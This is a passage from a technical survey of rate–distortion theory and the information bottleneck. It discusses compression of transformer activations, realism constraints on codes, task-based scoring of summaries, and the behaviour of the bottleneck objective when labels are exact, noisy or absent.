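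Changing compression directly would give better evidence of cause and effect. *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* describes a training algorithm that alternates between memorising and compressing. In a GPT-2 model, the algorithm halved a measure of the entropy of the representations and lowered the cross-entropy loss by 4.8%. This suggests that encouraging compression can help, although the algorithm may also improve training in other ways.

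### The bits needed to transmit activations

One can also measure a representation's rate by building a code for it and counting the bits. De Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026), in *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference*, did this for GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 successive blocks of layers. They imagined one device running the first few blocks and sending the activations to a second device, which runs the rest. They trained the model and the code together to minimise a weighted sum of the bits sent and the prediction loss.

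Sending the activations uncompressed takes 12,288 bits per token, but the best code needed about 150 for the activations after block 3, with no loss of accuracy. Activations from deeper blocks were harder to compress. The table gives results for two entropy models, which are the parts of the code that assign probabilities to activation values. The simple one uses only a short summary of the activations, while the complex one also uses the activations already sent. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so lower is better.

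| Activations taken after | Simple model, bits per token | Perplexity | Complex model, bits per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 3 | 133 | 21.35 | 144 | 22.31 |
| Block 6 | 217 | 22.30 | 269 | 22.23 |
| Block 9 | 292 | 22.30 | 420 | 22.26 |

At a perplexity of about 22.3, the complex model needed almost three times as many bits after block 9 as after block 3. A second language model and an image transformer showed the same trend. In ResNet 34, a convolutional image network, the rate instead fell from 4.75 bits per pixel at the earliest layer tested to 1.20 at the deepest. The difference therefore seems to come from the architecture rather than from language.

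The data processing inequality implies that later blocks cannot contain more information about the input than earlier ones. De Andrade and colleagues attribute the rising rate to the limits of their codes. A code uses extra bits when it assumes the wrong probabilities, and this excess can grow with depth even if the entropy of the activations does not. GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible tokens, so sending the tokens themselves would take at most 16 bits each. The second device could then recompute every activation from them. Most of the 133 to 420 bits in the table therefore reflect the difficulty of coding activations, not the information they contain.

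De Andrade and colleagues identify two causes. Deeper transformer activations spread over a larger volume, so a code that rounds them to whole numbers has more values to distinguish. Deeper activations also have a higher Rademacher complexity, a measure of how closely they can match random noise, which makes it harder to learn a code that works on new text. The two measures had average correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 with the rate. But the researchers tested only three depths in each model, and any two quantities that both rise across three points have a correlation of at least 0.5.

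These results compare layers of a trained model rather than stages of training, so they do not contradict a compression phase. They do show that averaging over layers can hide large differences between them, and that a code's length depends heavily on the training objective. When de Andrade and colleagues applied standard lossless compression software to the activations of an ordinary GPT-2, trained only to predict text, it saved less than 4% of the bits.

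### Comparison with human categories

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, asked whether language models balance compression against meaning the way people do. They used 1,049 items from 1970s psychology experiments that sorted words such as "robin" and "chair" into 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, and had people rate how typical each item was of its category. Shani and colleagues compared these judgements with the embeddings, the vectors that represent each word, from more than 40 models.

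They had no outside target Y, so they used a rate–distortion objective:

I(X;C) + β × (average squared distance from each item to its cluster's centre)

Here X is the item, C is its cluster, and β multiplies the distortion.

Clusters of the models' embeddings matched human categories well above chance, with an average agreement of about 0.55 at each model's best layer (0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match). The models were much worse at reflecting how typical people consider an item to be of its category. For most models, the similarity between an item's embedding and its category's embedding had a correlation below 0.2 with people's typicality ratings.

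With β = 1, the models' clusters also scored better on the objective than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep less efficient categories that preserve more meaning. But the design of the comparison favours the models' clusters. The researchers formed them with k-means, the Lloyd algorithm described earlier, which reduces squared distance in the model's embedding space. They then scored the human categories by distances in the same space. People did not choose their categories to be compact there, so a worse score is weak evidence of how efficiently people represent concepts.

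Among 13 models, a better score on this objective did not significantly predict performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (r = −0.20, p = 0.51). With so few models, a true correlation as strong as the 0.52 Conklin and colleagues found could easily have gone undetected. The two studies also measured different things, since the clustering objective excludes information about the text that follows.

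Shani and colleagues also examined 57 checkpoints of an earlier OLMo model with 7 billion parameters. Agreement with human categories rose quickly over the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps and then improved slowly. Over the later steps, the best agreement moved from layer 29 to layer 23. This resembles the two phases in OLMo2, with fast early learning followed by slow reorganisation. But a model can change where it represents categories without discarding information about its input.

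## When the right distortion measure is unknown

As the example with variances of 16, 4 and 1 showed, a code that is optimal for one distortion measure can discard information needed for low distortion under another, and no change to the decoder can recover it.

Information theorists call this problem mismatch. *Mismatched Rate-Distortion Theory* (2022) defines it with two measures, where the encoder picks the codeword that minimises d₀ but the user judges the result by d₁. *Information-Theoretic Foundations of Mismatched Decoding* (2020) gives two motivating cases, an unknown measure and a designer who settles on a new measure after building the code, but calls this standard definition questionable for both because choosing the best codebook requires knowing both d₀ and d₁. The definition fits better when the designer knows about the mismatch, as when an encoder has to compute squared error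 with low-precision arithmetic.

Squared error also favours blurred images. Suppose the decoder can't tell from the code whether a pixel is black (0) or white (1), and both are equally likely. Outputting grey (0.5) gives a squared error of 0.25 either way, while picking black or white at random gives 0.5 on average. When the decoder is unsure where a sharp edge lies, it therefore minimises squared error by drawing a grey band, even if no original image contains one. Stavrou, Serra and Kountouris warn in *Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) that reconstructions with low distortion can look implausible or even mislead.

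When the right distortion measure is unknown, researchers have left the measure open until the code is used, added a requirement that outputs be realistic, scored performance on a task, or specified a relevance variable.

### Codes that receive the measure at the last moment

Mahmood and Wagner (2021), in *Lossy Compression with Universal Distortion*, study a code whose designer knows neither the distortion measure nor the source distribution. The encoder receives the measure along with the block to be compressed, and the decoder receives only the encoder's message. Every reconstructed block must stay within the distortion limit D, not just the average block.

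If there were only m possible measures, the designer could build a codebook for each one, and the encoder could begin each message with the index of the codebook it used. For blocks of n inputs, the index adds (ln m)/n nats per input. With a thousand measures and blocks of 10,000 inputs, that is about 0.0007 nats, or 0.001 bits, per input.

There are infinitely many distortion measures, but most of them are indistinguishable on blocks of finite length n. Suppose the source has J symbols and the decoder can output K symbols. The distortion between two blocks depends only on how often each of the JK pairs of symbols occurs, and the number of possible sets of counts grows only as a power of n. Two measures are interchangeable if the same sets of counts meet the distortion limit under both. Mahmood and Wagner show that the number of measures that differ in this sense also grows only as a power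 of n, so specifying one takes a number of bits proportional to ln n.

They prove three versions of the result. The last column gives the value of each formula's leading term for four source symbols, four output symbols and blocks of 10,000 symbols.

| What the guarantee covers | Compared with | Extra rate, nats per input | Example, bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources, measures and limits D at once | Best code of the same block length | (J²K² + J − 2) ln n / n | 0.34 |
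| All sources and all measures below a fixed maximum, for one D | Best code of the same block length | (JK + J) ln n / n | 0.027 |
| Each well-behaved pair of source and bounded measure separately | R(D) | (K/2 + 1) ln n / n | 0.004 |

In the second version, the encoder can be thought of as sending a rounded copy of the distortion measure, a table of JK numbers. Sending each number to a precision of about one part in n takes about ln n nats.

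The third version matches the best known result for a code designed for a known measure, so to leading order, not knowing the measure adds nothing to the rate in that version. But how large n must be can depend on the source and the measure. A follow-up, *Minimax Rate-Distortion* (Mahmood and Wagner, 2022), shows that a guarantee relative to R(D) that holds for all sources at once requires an extra rate of about 1/√n, which shrinks much more slowly.

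The values of the formulas also grow quickly with the number of symbols. For an image with a million pixels and 256 brightness levels, the second formula gives 1.3 bits per pixel.

These results all assume that the source produces independent symbols from a finite set, and that every source symbol has at least one output with zero distortion. They also assume that the distortion of a block is the average of a per-symbol measure, which excludes many judgements of whole images, such as whether a face is recognisable.

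The theory also assumes that somebody knows the distortion measure when the encoder runs. Mahmood and Wagner suggest that one user might prefer an image with invented fine detail and another a blurred one. Their code can serve either user, but it compresses the original again for each. This doesn't help a learner that must discard the original before knowing how it will use the representation.

### Adding a demand for realism

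Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, keep the distortion measure and add a second requirement, that outputs should look like genuine inputs. They treat this as a property of distributions. Outputs are perfectly realistic if the decoder produces each possible image as often as the source does, whether or not any particular output resembles its original. In this setting, T is a reconstruction of the same kind as X. The rate–distortion–perception function is

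R(D,P) = min I(X;T), over all p(t|x) with average d(X,T) ≤ D and δ(p_X, p_T) ≤ P

where δ is a divergence between the distribution of inputs and that of outputs, such as the KL divergence. At P = 0 the two distributions must be identical, and when P is unlimited the function is the ordinary R(D).

Requiring realistic output increases error, most clearly at a rate of zero, where the decoder receives no information about the input. It minimizes squared error by outputting the mean every time, for an error of σ². A realistic decoder has to output random draws from the source, which doubles the error to 2σ². Blau and Michaeli prove that requiring perfect realism raises the rate–distortion curve somewhere for nearly every distortion measure. The proof covers any measure for which some possible inputs are better constant guesses than others.

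For a fair bit, 0 and 1 are equally good guesses, and realism does not increase the rate needed for a given error rate. For the earlier source with 30% ones, the best code with 10% errors outputs ones only 25% of the time. Making it output 30% ones with the same error rate raises the rate slightly, from 0.412 to 0.426 bits. At a rate of zero, realism raises the error rate from 30% to 42%.

Under squared error, the cost of perfect realism has a limit:

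R(D,0) ≤ R(D/2)

In other words, a code can become perfectly realistic at the same rate by at most doubling its squared error. The proof builds such a code:

1. Take the best ordinary code at the given rate, with output T and error D.
2. Replace T with a random draw from p(x|t), the distribution of originals that could have produced it. These draws have the same overall distribution as the source.
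3. Given T, the original and the draw are independent, and each differs from T by a mean square of D. The squared error between them is therefore 2D.
4. The draw depends on the input only through T, so by the data processing inequality the rate has not risen.

Picking black or white at random for the uncertain pixel follows this recipe, which is why it doubled the error.

Blau and Michaeli illustrated the trade-off with 98 encoder–decoder pairs trained on handwritten digits. At two bits per image, an encoder can send only four different messages. Decoders trained for realism used random noise to produce many different, convincing digits, but most did not match the digit in the original. Decoders trained only for low squared error produced images that were more accurate on average but looked worse. Adding a term to the squared error that compared features from a trained classifier weakened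 the trade-off but did not remove it.

The 2019 paper proved that no code can beat R(D,P), but left open whether codes can reach it. Chen and Khisti (2026), in *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*, explain that the answer depends on what must look realistic, and sometimes on shared randomness. These are random bits that the encoder and decoder both have in advance and that carry no information about the input. If only each individual output must have the right distribution, codes can reach R(D,P) without any shared randomness. If whole blocks must have the right joint distribution, shared randomness matters. The table gives the lowest squared error for a Gaussian source with variance 1 at one bit per input, calculated from the published formulas:

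| Realism required | Shared random bits per input | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.250 |
| Each output separately | 0 | 0.268 |
| Whole blocks | Unlimited | 0.268 |
| Whole blocks | 1 | 0.323 |
| Whole blocks | 0 | 0.500 |

The value of 0.268 comes from rescaling. The best ordinary output has a variance of 0.75, and multiplying it by 1.155 restores the variance to 1. But one bit per input allows only 2^n messages for a block of n inputs, so rescaled blocks cannot reproduce the full variety of the source. Without shared randomness, the decoder has to supply that variety with noise that the encoder cannot predict, and the error is exactly twice that of the best ordinary output. Shared random bits let the encoder and decoder switch together among many codebooks, which adds variety with less error.

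Realism can also change which features a code keeps. Chen and Khisti report that when the realism limit matters, the optimal code for R(D,P) gives some bits to every component of a Gaussian source, however weak. For the components with variances of 16, 4 and 1, three bits and unlimited shared randomness give:

| Code | Bits for each component | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No realism required | 2, 1, 0 | 3.00 |
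| Perfect realism, best allocation | 1.83, 0.92, 0.25 | 3.42 |
| Perfect realism, ordinary allocation | 2, 1, 0 | 4.09 |

The weakest component now gets a quarter of a bit. But if whole blocks must be realistic and there is no shared randomness, the ordinary allocation remains optimal. The decoder then fills in the weakest component with plausible random values that carry no information about the original.

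The last row of the table shows the result of keeping the ordinary allocation and adapting only the decoder. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2026) study this kind of shortcut in *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Vector Gaussian Sources with Limited Common Randomness*. They divide the bits as usual, then divide the shared randomness, and use the resulting representation for every level of realism. They prove that its squared error is at most about 33% above the optimum, whatever the number of components, the rate and the amount of shared randomness. In the example it is 20% above. A system could therefore store one file and let each user choose between accuracy and realism when decoding it, at least for Gaussian sources under squared error.

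Computing R(D,P) for other sources is harder than computing R(D). Stavrou and colleagues describe an extension of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm in which each update depends on the output distribution it produces. Newton's method can solve for that distribution at each iteration if the divergence is smooth enough.

Even with these results, realism does not remove the need to choose a measure, because the definition still contains d and adds δ. According to *A Synonymous Variational Perspective on the Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2026), using a divergence to represent perceived quality is a modelling assumption that nobody has derived from first principles. Someone also has to choose the reference distribution. *What makes an image realistic?* (2024) points out that a handwritten digit is realistic among other digits but not among photographs.

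Matching distributions may also be a stricter requirement than any viewer could check. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025) defines realism by whether a critic who inspects single outputs or batches can detect a problem. Under this definition, codes need no shared randomness unless the batches are impractically large. *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* (2026) describes a version with a very broad set of critics, in which long outputs must pass essentially every statistical test that a computer could run. None of these tests compares an output with its original, so fidelity still depends on d.

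### Scoring a summary by the questions it answers

In *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*, Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026) measure a summary's distortion by performance on a task, because comparing the summary with its source word by word makes little sense. They break a document into assertions and write questions that the assertions answer. If a summary helps to answer k of N questions, its distortion is N − k. The rate is the number of words in the summary.

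Gong and colleagues tested this on passages of about 5,000 tokens from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. The language model GPT-5.2 arranged each passage's content in a hierarchy from main points to details, and wrote multiple-choice questions for each level. Other models then summarised the passages at several lengths, and GPT-4.1-mini answered the questions using only the summaries. The researchers plotted the share of wrong answers against summary length.

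Larger models generally reduced their errors faster as summaries grew. Below about 300 words, the smaller GPT-5-nano and GPT-4.1-mini did about as well as larger models, but beyond 500 words they gained little from the extra length. On some curves, longer summaries even led to more wrong answers, which cannot happen with a true rate–distortion function. Gong and colleagues suggest that the longer summaries may have contained inconsistencies or invented facts that caused errors in the question-answering model's responses.

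They also define an ideal curve, which keeps the k assertions that take the fewest words to state. If four assertions take 6, 9, 15 and 20 words, answering three of the four questions takes 30 words. This is not a strict lower bound, because a well-written sentence can state two assertions in fewer words than they take separately. The model answering the questions can also guess or use what it already knows, so some answers may be correct even at a rate of zero.

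The ideal curve also depends on which questions are asked. Gong and colleagues give all questions at the same level equal weight, so the ideal summary keeps the shortest facts rather than the most important ones. They leave the relative weight of different levels to the task. In this experiment, GPT-5.2 selected which facts counted, using a prompt to prefer fewer, higher-level points. A lawyer and a historian would probably ask different questions about the same document, and a summary that scored well for one might score badly for the other.

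### Choosing a target and a loss

The information bottleneck replaces the list of questions with a relevance variable Y, but the user still has to choose Y, and the four-symbol example showed that this choice can change the best code. Without labels, a designer can instead define distortion by which changes to the input should not matter, but still has to choose those changes.

There are good arguments for the bottleneck's second choice, logarithmic loss. *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* notes that among losses that reward honest forecasts, it is the only one that depends solely on the probability assigned to the actual outcome. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (2014) goes further by showing that a single data-processing requirement makes logarithmic loss the only option. According to *Vector Gaussian CEO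 Problem Under Logarithmic Loss and Applications* (2018), this result holds under mild conditions when the target has more than two possible values.

The requirement is that replacing the target Y with a summary that keeps everything relevant should not make the same evidence look more valuable. Squared error violates this, since doubling all the numbers in the target quadruples the measured benefit. The requirement is reasonable if the values of Y are only names, such as the words in a transcript. If Y is a temperature or a price, the sizes of errors may matter, and a user has good reason to reject the requirement.

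*Universality of Logarithmic Loss in Lossy Compression* (2017) offers another argument. It shows that every fixed-length lossy compression problem has an equivalent problem under logarithmic loss with the same best codes. Because different distortion measures have different best codes, the equivalent problem must depend on the original measure, so the result does not help a designer who does not know that measure.

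Kamatsuka and Yoshida (2026), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Method*, make the loss an explicit part of the problem. They suppose that someone will use T to choose an action a and will then suffer a loss ℓ(y,a). The value of T is the amount by which it reduces the lowest achievable average loss:

value(T) = (lowest average loss without T) − (lowest average loss with T)

Decision theorists call this the expected value of sample information. If the action is a forecast with logarithmic loss, the value is H(Y) − H(Y|T) = I(T;Y), which gives the ordinary bottleneck. For a numerical estimate with squared-error loss, it is the average reduction in the variance of Y. For a single guess that is either right or wrong, it is the reduction in the error rate.

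The generalised problem is to minimise I(X;T) − β × value(T). If a(t) is the action taken after seeing t, the encoder has the familiar exponential form:

p(t|x) = p(t) exp(−β Σ p(y|x) ℓ(y, a(t))) / Z(x)

The sum runs over y and gives the average loss from acting on t when the input is x, so it serves as the distortion d(x,t). The algorithm works like the original bottleneck algorithm, except that it chooses the best action for each t instead of updating the forecast p(y|t). Under logarithmic loss, the best action is that forecast, so the two algorithms are the same. Both algorithms can stop at a solution that is not the best overall. Values of β can't be compared between losses, because β now converts units of loss into nats.

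Kamatsuka and Yoshida give an example in which X and Y can each be 1, 2 or 3 and T has two possible values. The average of Y is 2.64 when X = 1, 1.87 when X = 2 and 2.19 when X = 3. They compare encoders for logarithmic loss and squared error at the same rate, about 0.36 bits. The paper prints the two encoders with their labels exchanged, since each satisfies the algorithm's equations only under the other loss. With the labels corrected, the results are:

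| Loss | Chance of the first representation for X = 1, 2, 3 | I(T;Y), bits | Reduction in the variance of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 34%, 99%, 94% | 0.0580 | 0.0442 |
| Squared error | 20%, 96%, 78% | 0.0558 | 0.0460 |

Under squared error, only the average of Y matters. Input 3 has an average between those of the other two inputs, so the encoder assigns it less decisively. Under logarithmic loss, the whole forecast matters, and the encoder groups input 3 more firmly with input 2. Each encoder does about 4% better than the other on its own loss, so the choice between the two losses matters little here.

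It would matter much more to someone who had to make a single guess at Y. With either encoder, the most likely value of Y is 3 whichever representation appears. Since 3 is also the best guess without any information, neither representation helps. The original input does help, because when X = 2 the best guess is 1.

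## When the label is a function of the input

Most classification datasets give each image or document a single label. Y is then a function of X, Y = f(X), so H(Y|X) = 0 and I(X;Y) = H(Y). *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows that β then no longer controls the amount of compression, and that codes with no apparent use become optimal. In that paper β multiplies the compression term, so the values of β below are the reciprocals of the paper's.

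### A straight line and a corner

I(T;Y) can never exceed the rate I(X;T) or the label's entropy H(Y). With exact labels, some code always reaches the lower of these two limits, so the information curve is

highest I(T;Y) = min(I(X;T), H(Y))

The curve follows the diagonal to a corner, where T is the label, and is flat after that. Armstrong obtains the same curve by noting that the label is a sufficient statistic for itself. Compressing X is therefore equivalent to compressing Y, and the only useful rate is information about Y.

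For any β above 1,

I(X;T) − βI(T;Y) ≥ (1 − β) I(T;Y) ≥ (1 − β) H(Y)

and reporting the label attains this lower bound. The table shows the objective for four codes when X is one of 1,000 equally likely images in ten equally common classes, so that H(Y) is 3.32 bits. Lower values are better.

| Code | I(X;T), bits | I(T;Y), bits | β = 0.9 | β = 1 | β = 1.1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
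| Ignore the image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Report the label half the time | 1.66 | 1.66 | 0.17 | 0 | −0.17 | −14.9 |
| Report the label | 3.32 | 3.32 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.33 | −29.9 |
| Copy the image | 9.97 | 3.32 | 6.98 | 6.64 | 6.31 | −23.3 |

The best code carries no information about the image when β is below 1, and encodes only the label when β is above 1, however large β is. At β = 1, every point on the diagonal is equally good. Sweeping β therefore finds only the two ends of the diagonal. This is convenient for finding the corner, the smallest code that loses nothing about the label, because any β above 1 works, but adjusting β cannot select a two-bit code.

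### Reporting the label or a blank

The second code in the table belongs to a family that covers the whole diagonal. Each code in the family sends the label with probability α and a blank otherwise. A blank leaves all H(Y) bits of uncertainty about the label, and the label leaves none, so I(T;Y) = αH(Y). The code depends on the image only through its label, so its rate is also αH(Y).

At α = 1/2, the code has 1.66 bits on both axes and is optimal for its rate, but it has learned no graded structure. It identifies the class completely or not at all, and never records that an image belongs to one of a few similar classes.

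Kolchinsky and colleagues contrast this with the compression a user might want for ImageNet, whose classes include border collies, golden retrievers, teapots and coffeepots. A useful code might merge the two dog breeds into one group and the two kinds of pot into another. Merging ten equally common classes into five pairs gives 2.32 bits on both axes. All 945 possible pairings give the same result, as does a code that reports the label 70% of the time and a blank otherwise. The bottleneck objective gives all these codes the same score, but someone guessing the class would be right 73% of the time with the blank code and 50% of the time with the pairs.

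The bottleneck's distortion measure compares forecasts of the label Y. If the input determines the label, the forecast for a collie gives zero probability to both "retriever" and "teapot", so under this measure a collie is as different from a retriever as from a teapot.

The deterministic bottleneck, which penalizes the entropy H(T) instead of the rate, rules out the blank codes. A code that reports the label half the time has an entropy of 2.66 bits, one bit more than the information it provides. But every grouping of labels still lies on the diagonal, so pairing collies with teapots still scores as well as pairing them with retrievers. Varying β also fails in the same way, because the corner is optimal for every value above 1.

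### Layers of an accurate network

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby suggested that successive layers of a network trade information about the label for more compression. Kolchinsky and colleagues prove that this cannot happen in a network that makes no errors. If the last hidden layer determines the right label, it holds all H(Y) bits of information about the label. The earlier layers hold at least as much, by the data processing inequality, and no layer can hold more than H(Y). All the layers therefore lie on the flat part of the curve and can differ only in how much other information about the input they keep.

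A low error rate leaves little more room. Fano's inequality states that with K classes and an error rate of e,

H(Y|T) ≤ H₂(e) + e log₂(K − 1)

With ten equally common classes and a 1% error rate, the right-hand side is 0.11 bits, so the layers can differ by at most that much in their information about the label, out of a possible 3.32 bits. The argument rules out only the exchange of one kind of information for the other, so training may still make later layers discard irrelevant detail.

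### Penalising a convex function of the rate

To reach the rest of the curve, Kolchinsky and colleagues square the rate and maximise

I(T;Y) − λI(X;T)²

where the weight λ multiplies the compression term. On the diagonal, an extra bit of rate always adds one bit about the label, but its cost, 2λ × I(X;T), now rises with the rate. The two balance at a rate of 1/(2λ), or at the corner if that comes first. Each point on the diagonal below the corner thus has its own λ.

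They tested both objectives on the MNIST digits, using a network with a two-unit bottleneck layer and added noise to keep the rate finite. For each value of the weight β, they trained 20 networks and kept the best. The ordinary objective produced only three kinds of solution: an uncompressed code with a rate of about 8 nats, the corner solution, and a collapsed code that did not depend on the image. The code collapsed when β fell below about 2.2, rather than the theoretical value of 1. They attribute this difference to approximations in the training.

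The squared objective did produce intermediate codes, in which the network merged digits into clusters. The table compares their rates with those the formula predicts for ten equally common digits.

| λ, per nat | Predicted rate, nats | Clusters found | Entropy of the clusters, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.30 | 10 | 2.30 |
| 0.2 | 2.30 | 6 | At most 1.79 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 3 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

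The networks moved along the curve in the right direction but compressed more than the formula says they should.

In *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian*, Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2019) prove that the square can be replaced by any increasing, strictly convex function u (one whose slope keeps rising), which gives the penalty λu(I(X;T)). The weight λ that selects a rate r is the slope of the information curve at r divided by the slope of u at r. With exact labels the curve is known, so a user can calculate the weight for a chosen rate instead of training many networks to find it. *Stable and Convexified Information Bottleneck Optimization via Symbolic Continuation and Entropy-Regularized Trajectories* (2025) proposes a convex penalty to prevent abrupt changes in the encoder as β varies.

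If the curve is unknown, one can still target a chosen rate r* with a very steep penalty. Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues use u = exp(η(I(X;T) − r*)), which puts the optimum on the diagonal at r* − ln(λη)/η, where λ is the penalty's weight. For η = 200 and r* = 2 bits, raising λ from 0.01 to 1 moves the optimum only from 1.997 to 1.974 bits. Their MNIST networks settled near 2 bits over a range of λ. On TREC-6, a set of questions in six classes, the rate also reached a target of 16 bits. A six-way label has at most 2.58 bits of entropy, so the penalty there capped the rate but did not produce an efficient code.

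None of these penalties removes the blank codes. Each objective depends on a code only through I(X;T) and I(T;Y), so a blank code scores the same as any other code with the same two values. The MNIST networks formed clusters because their encoder adds the same Gaussian noise to every image and so cannot send a blank at random. The clusters also meant little. At λ = 0.5, one run put the 1s in one cluster, the 7s in another and the other eight digits in a third, while other runs with the same weight grouped the digits differently. Making the objective prefer groups of similar classes would require specifying how similar the classes are, which amounts to supplying a distortion measure after all.

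### Nearly exact labels

Similar results hold when a few labels depart from the rule Y = f(X). Let ε be twice the probability of such a departure, and let |Y| be the number of labels. Kolchinsky and colleagues prove that at every rate some code that reports f(X) or a constant comes within

γ = −3ε log ε + 5ε log |Y|

of the information curve. For small ε the first term dominates, so the shortfall is of order −ε log ε. They also show that for a fixed β above 1, the optimal code has both its rate and its information about Y close to H(Y). With ten equally common classes and 0.1% departures, γ is 0.09 bits, and at β = 2 both quantities are within 0.17 bits of the corner.

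When 1% of labels depart from the function, γ is already 0.67 bits, but the bound is loose. If the departing labels are spread evenly over the other nine classes, a code that reports the class half the time gives 1.60 bits about the label at a rate of 1.66 bits. No code at that rate can give more than 1.66 bits about the label, so this one falls short of the best possible by at most 0.06 bits.

### Noisy labels

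With more noise, the outcome depends on which labels get confused. Suppose collies, retrievers, teapots and coffeepots are equally common. Labellers mistake each dog for the other 30% of the time and each pot for the other 30% of the time, but never mistake a dog for a pot. Two groupings have a rate of 1 bit:

| Grouping | I(T;Y) with exact labels, bits | I(T;Y) with these errors, bits |
|---|---|---|
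| Dogs and pots | 1 | 1 |
| Collies with teapots, retrievers with coffeepots | 1 | 0.12 |

The errors make the forecasts for the two dogs similar, so merging them now loses less information about the label. For any β between 1 and 6.25, the sensible grouping is the optimal code. Label noise of this kind gives information about similarity that exact labels lack.

Part of the original problem remains. *Bottleneck Problems* (Asoodeh and Calmon, 2020) shows that the curve starts along the diagonal exactly when some feature of the input can also be determined without error from the label. Here that feature is whether the image shows a dog or a pot, so the curve follows the diagonal up to 1 bit. A code that outputs "dog", "pot" or a blank is optimal anywhere on that stretch.

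Asoodeh and Calmon prove that the curve also stays straight when some labels are missing. If each label is replaced by "unknown" with probability δ, the slope is 1 − δ until the code identifies the class. The blank codes stay optimal, and β again selects only the ends of the line.

The curve has no straight stretch when two equally common labels are flipped at random, as in the earlier four-symbol example. At a rate of 0.531 bits, the best code there carries 0.320 bits about Y, while a blank code carries 0.282. The blank code is no longer optimal, but the best code only reports the odd-or-even bit with random errors, which is hardly more interesting. This follows from Armstrong's result on sufficient statistics. If the noise depends only on the true class, the best code uses nothing else about the image.

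Kolchinsky and colleagues cite an earlier result that the curve has no straight segment if every label is possible for every input. A ten-class example contradicts this. Suppose 20% of labels are changed, each to one of the other nine at random. A code that names the true class 53% of the time, and otherwise names another at random, has a rate of 0.83 bits and carries 0.54 bits about the label, or 0.65 bits per bit of rate. Naming the class without error gives 0.59, and very noisy codes approach 0.60. Because an intermediate code is the most efficient, using it part of the time and sending a blank otherwise traces a straight line from the origin. As β rises past about 1.54, the optimal rate jumps from zero to about 0.83 bits.

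Jumps also appear in practice. In *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, Wu and Fischer (2020) trained variational bottleneck networks at many values of β on CIFAR-10 photographs with 20% label noise. Accuracy rose in several distinct steps, and they link each step to the network starting to learn new classes. They conjecture that the number of steps is at most one less than the number of classes. Sweeping β can therefore find codes that separate some classes but not others, which it cannot do with exact labels.

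### Labels in a finite sample

A training set usually contains each image only once, so, as Kolchinsky and colleagues point out, every training image has exactly one recorded label, even if the labelling was noisy. In the ten-class example with 20% noise, an image provides 1.97 bits about its label, but a calculation from the sample gives the full 3.32 bits. The sample's information curve is again a diagonal with a corner, and to reach that corner a code has to memorise the wrong labels along with the right ones.

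A network may not be able to fit individual labels that closely, and the β at which it starts to learn is some evidence of whether it can. Wu and colleagues prove that this threshold is β = 1 when the labels are exact. But the networks they trained on 0s and 1s with flipped labels needed a β above 3.25, so they evidently responded to the overall noise rate rather than to each recorded label. Smaller networks needed a larger β, because a network that cannot separate two classes has the same uncertainty as one trained on noisy labels.

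On CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, learning began at β = 1.048. If the noise had been spread evenly over the classes, learning would have begun near β = 1.54, so either the noise was uneven or the networks had fitted some individual wrong labels.

The result about layers also holds for noisy labels if the network has memorised its training set and the measurements use that set. On new images, no network can predict random label errors, so later layers can trade information about the label for compression.

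## When there are no labels

Most images, recordings and web pages come without labels, so they lack the Y that the bottleneck requires. Using the input X itself as Y does not help, because the objective I(X;T) − βI(T;Y) then becomes (1 − β)I(X;T), which depends on how much information T keeps but not on which features it keeps. Measuring reconstruction error instead means choosing a distortion measure again.

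Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020) show in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck* that compression without labels always needs some assumption about Y. If a noiseless encoder discards any information about a discrete input, there is some label that the input helps to predict and the representation does not. In the four-symbol example, an encoder that records only whether the symbol is odd or even keeps no information about a label that depends on whether the symbol is in the lower or upper half. Federici and colleagues also state the theorem for noisy encoders, where it can fail. For example, a copy of a fair bit with 10% errors loses some information about the bit but keeps a little about every label that depends on it.

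Researchers have based the assumption on a second view of the same object, changes that should not affect the label, the geometry of the representations, and the learner's computing power.

### A second view of the same object

Federici and colleagues use a second view as the target. The two views might be photographs of an object from different angles, or a picture and its tags. Call the views X₁ and X₂, and let T be a representation of X₁. The objective is to

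minimise I(X₁;T|X₂) − λI(X₂;T)

This is the conditional entropy bottleneck with X₂ in place of Y, so the first term penalises superfluous information.

Whether T keeps the label depends on what the views share. Suppose T keeps everything that X₁ reveals about X₂, so that I(X₁;X₂|T) = 0. The label information lost by replacing X₁ with T is I(X₁;Y|T), and two steps bound it:

1. Adding X₂ to Y cannot reduce the information, so I(X₁;Y|T) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|T) + I(X₁;Y|X₂,T). The first term on the right is zero.
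2. T comes from X₁ alone, so knowing T as well as X₂ leaves X₁ with no more to add about Y. Therefore I(X₁;Y|X₂,T) ≤ I(X₁;Y|X₂).

The loss is at most I(X₁;Y|X₂), the label information in the first view that the second lacks. It is zero if X₂ alone predicts Y as well as both views together. Federici and colleagues assume this is true of each view, a condition they call mutual redundancy. Under this assumption, T also predicts the label as well as both views together.

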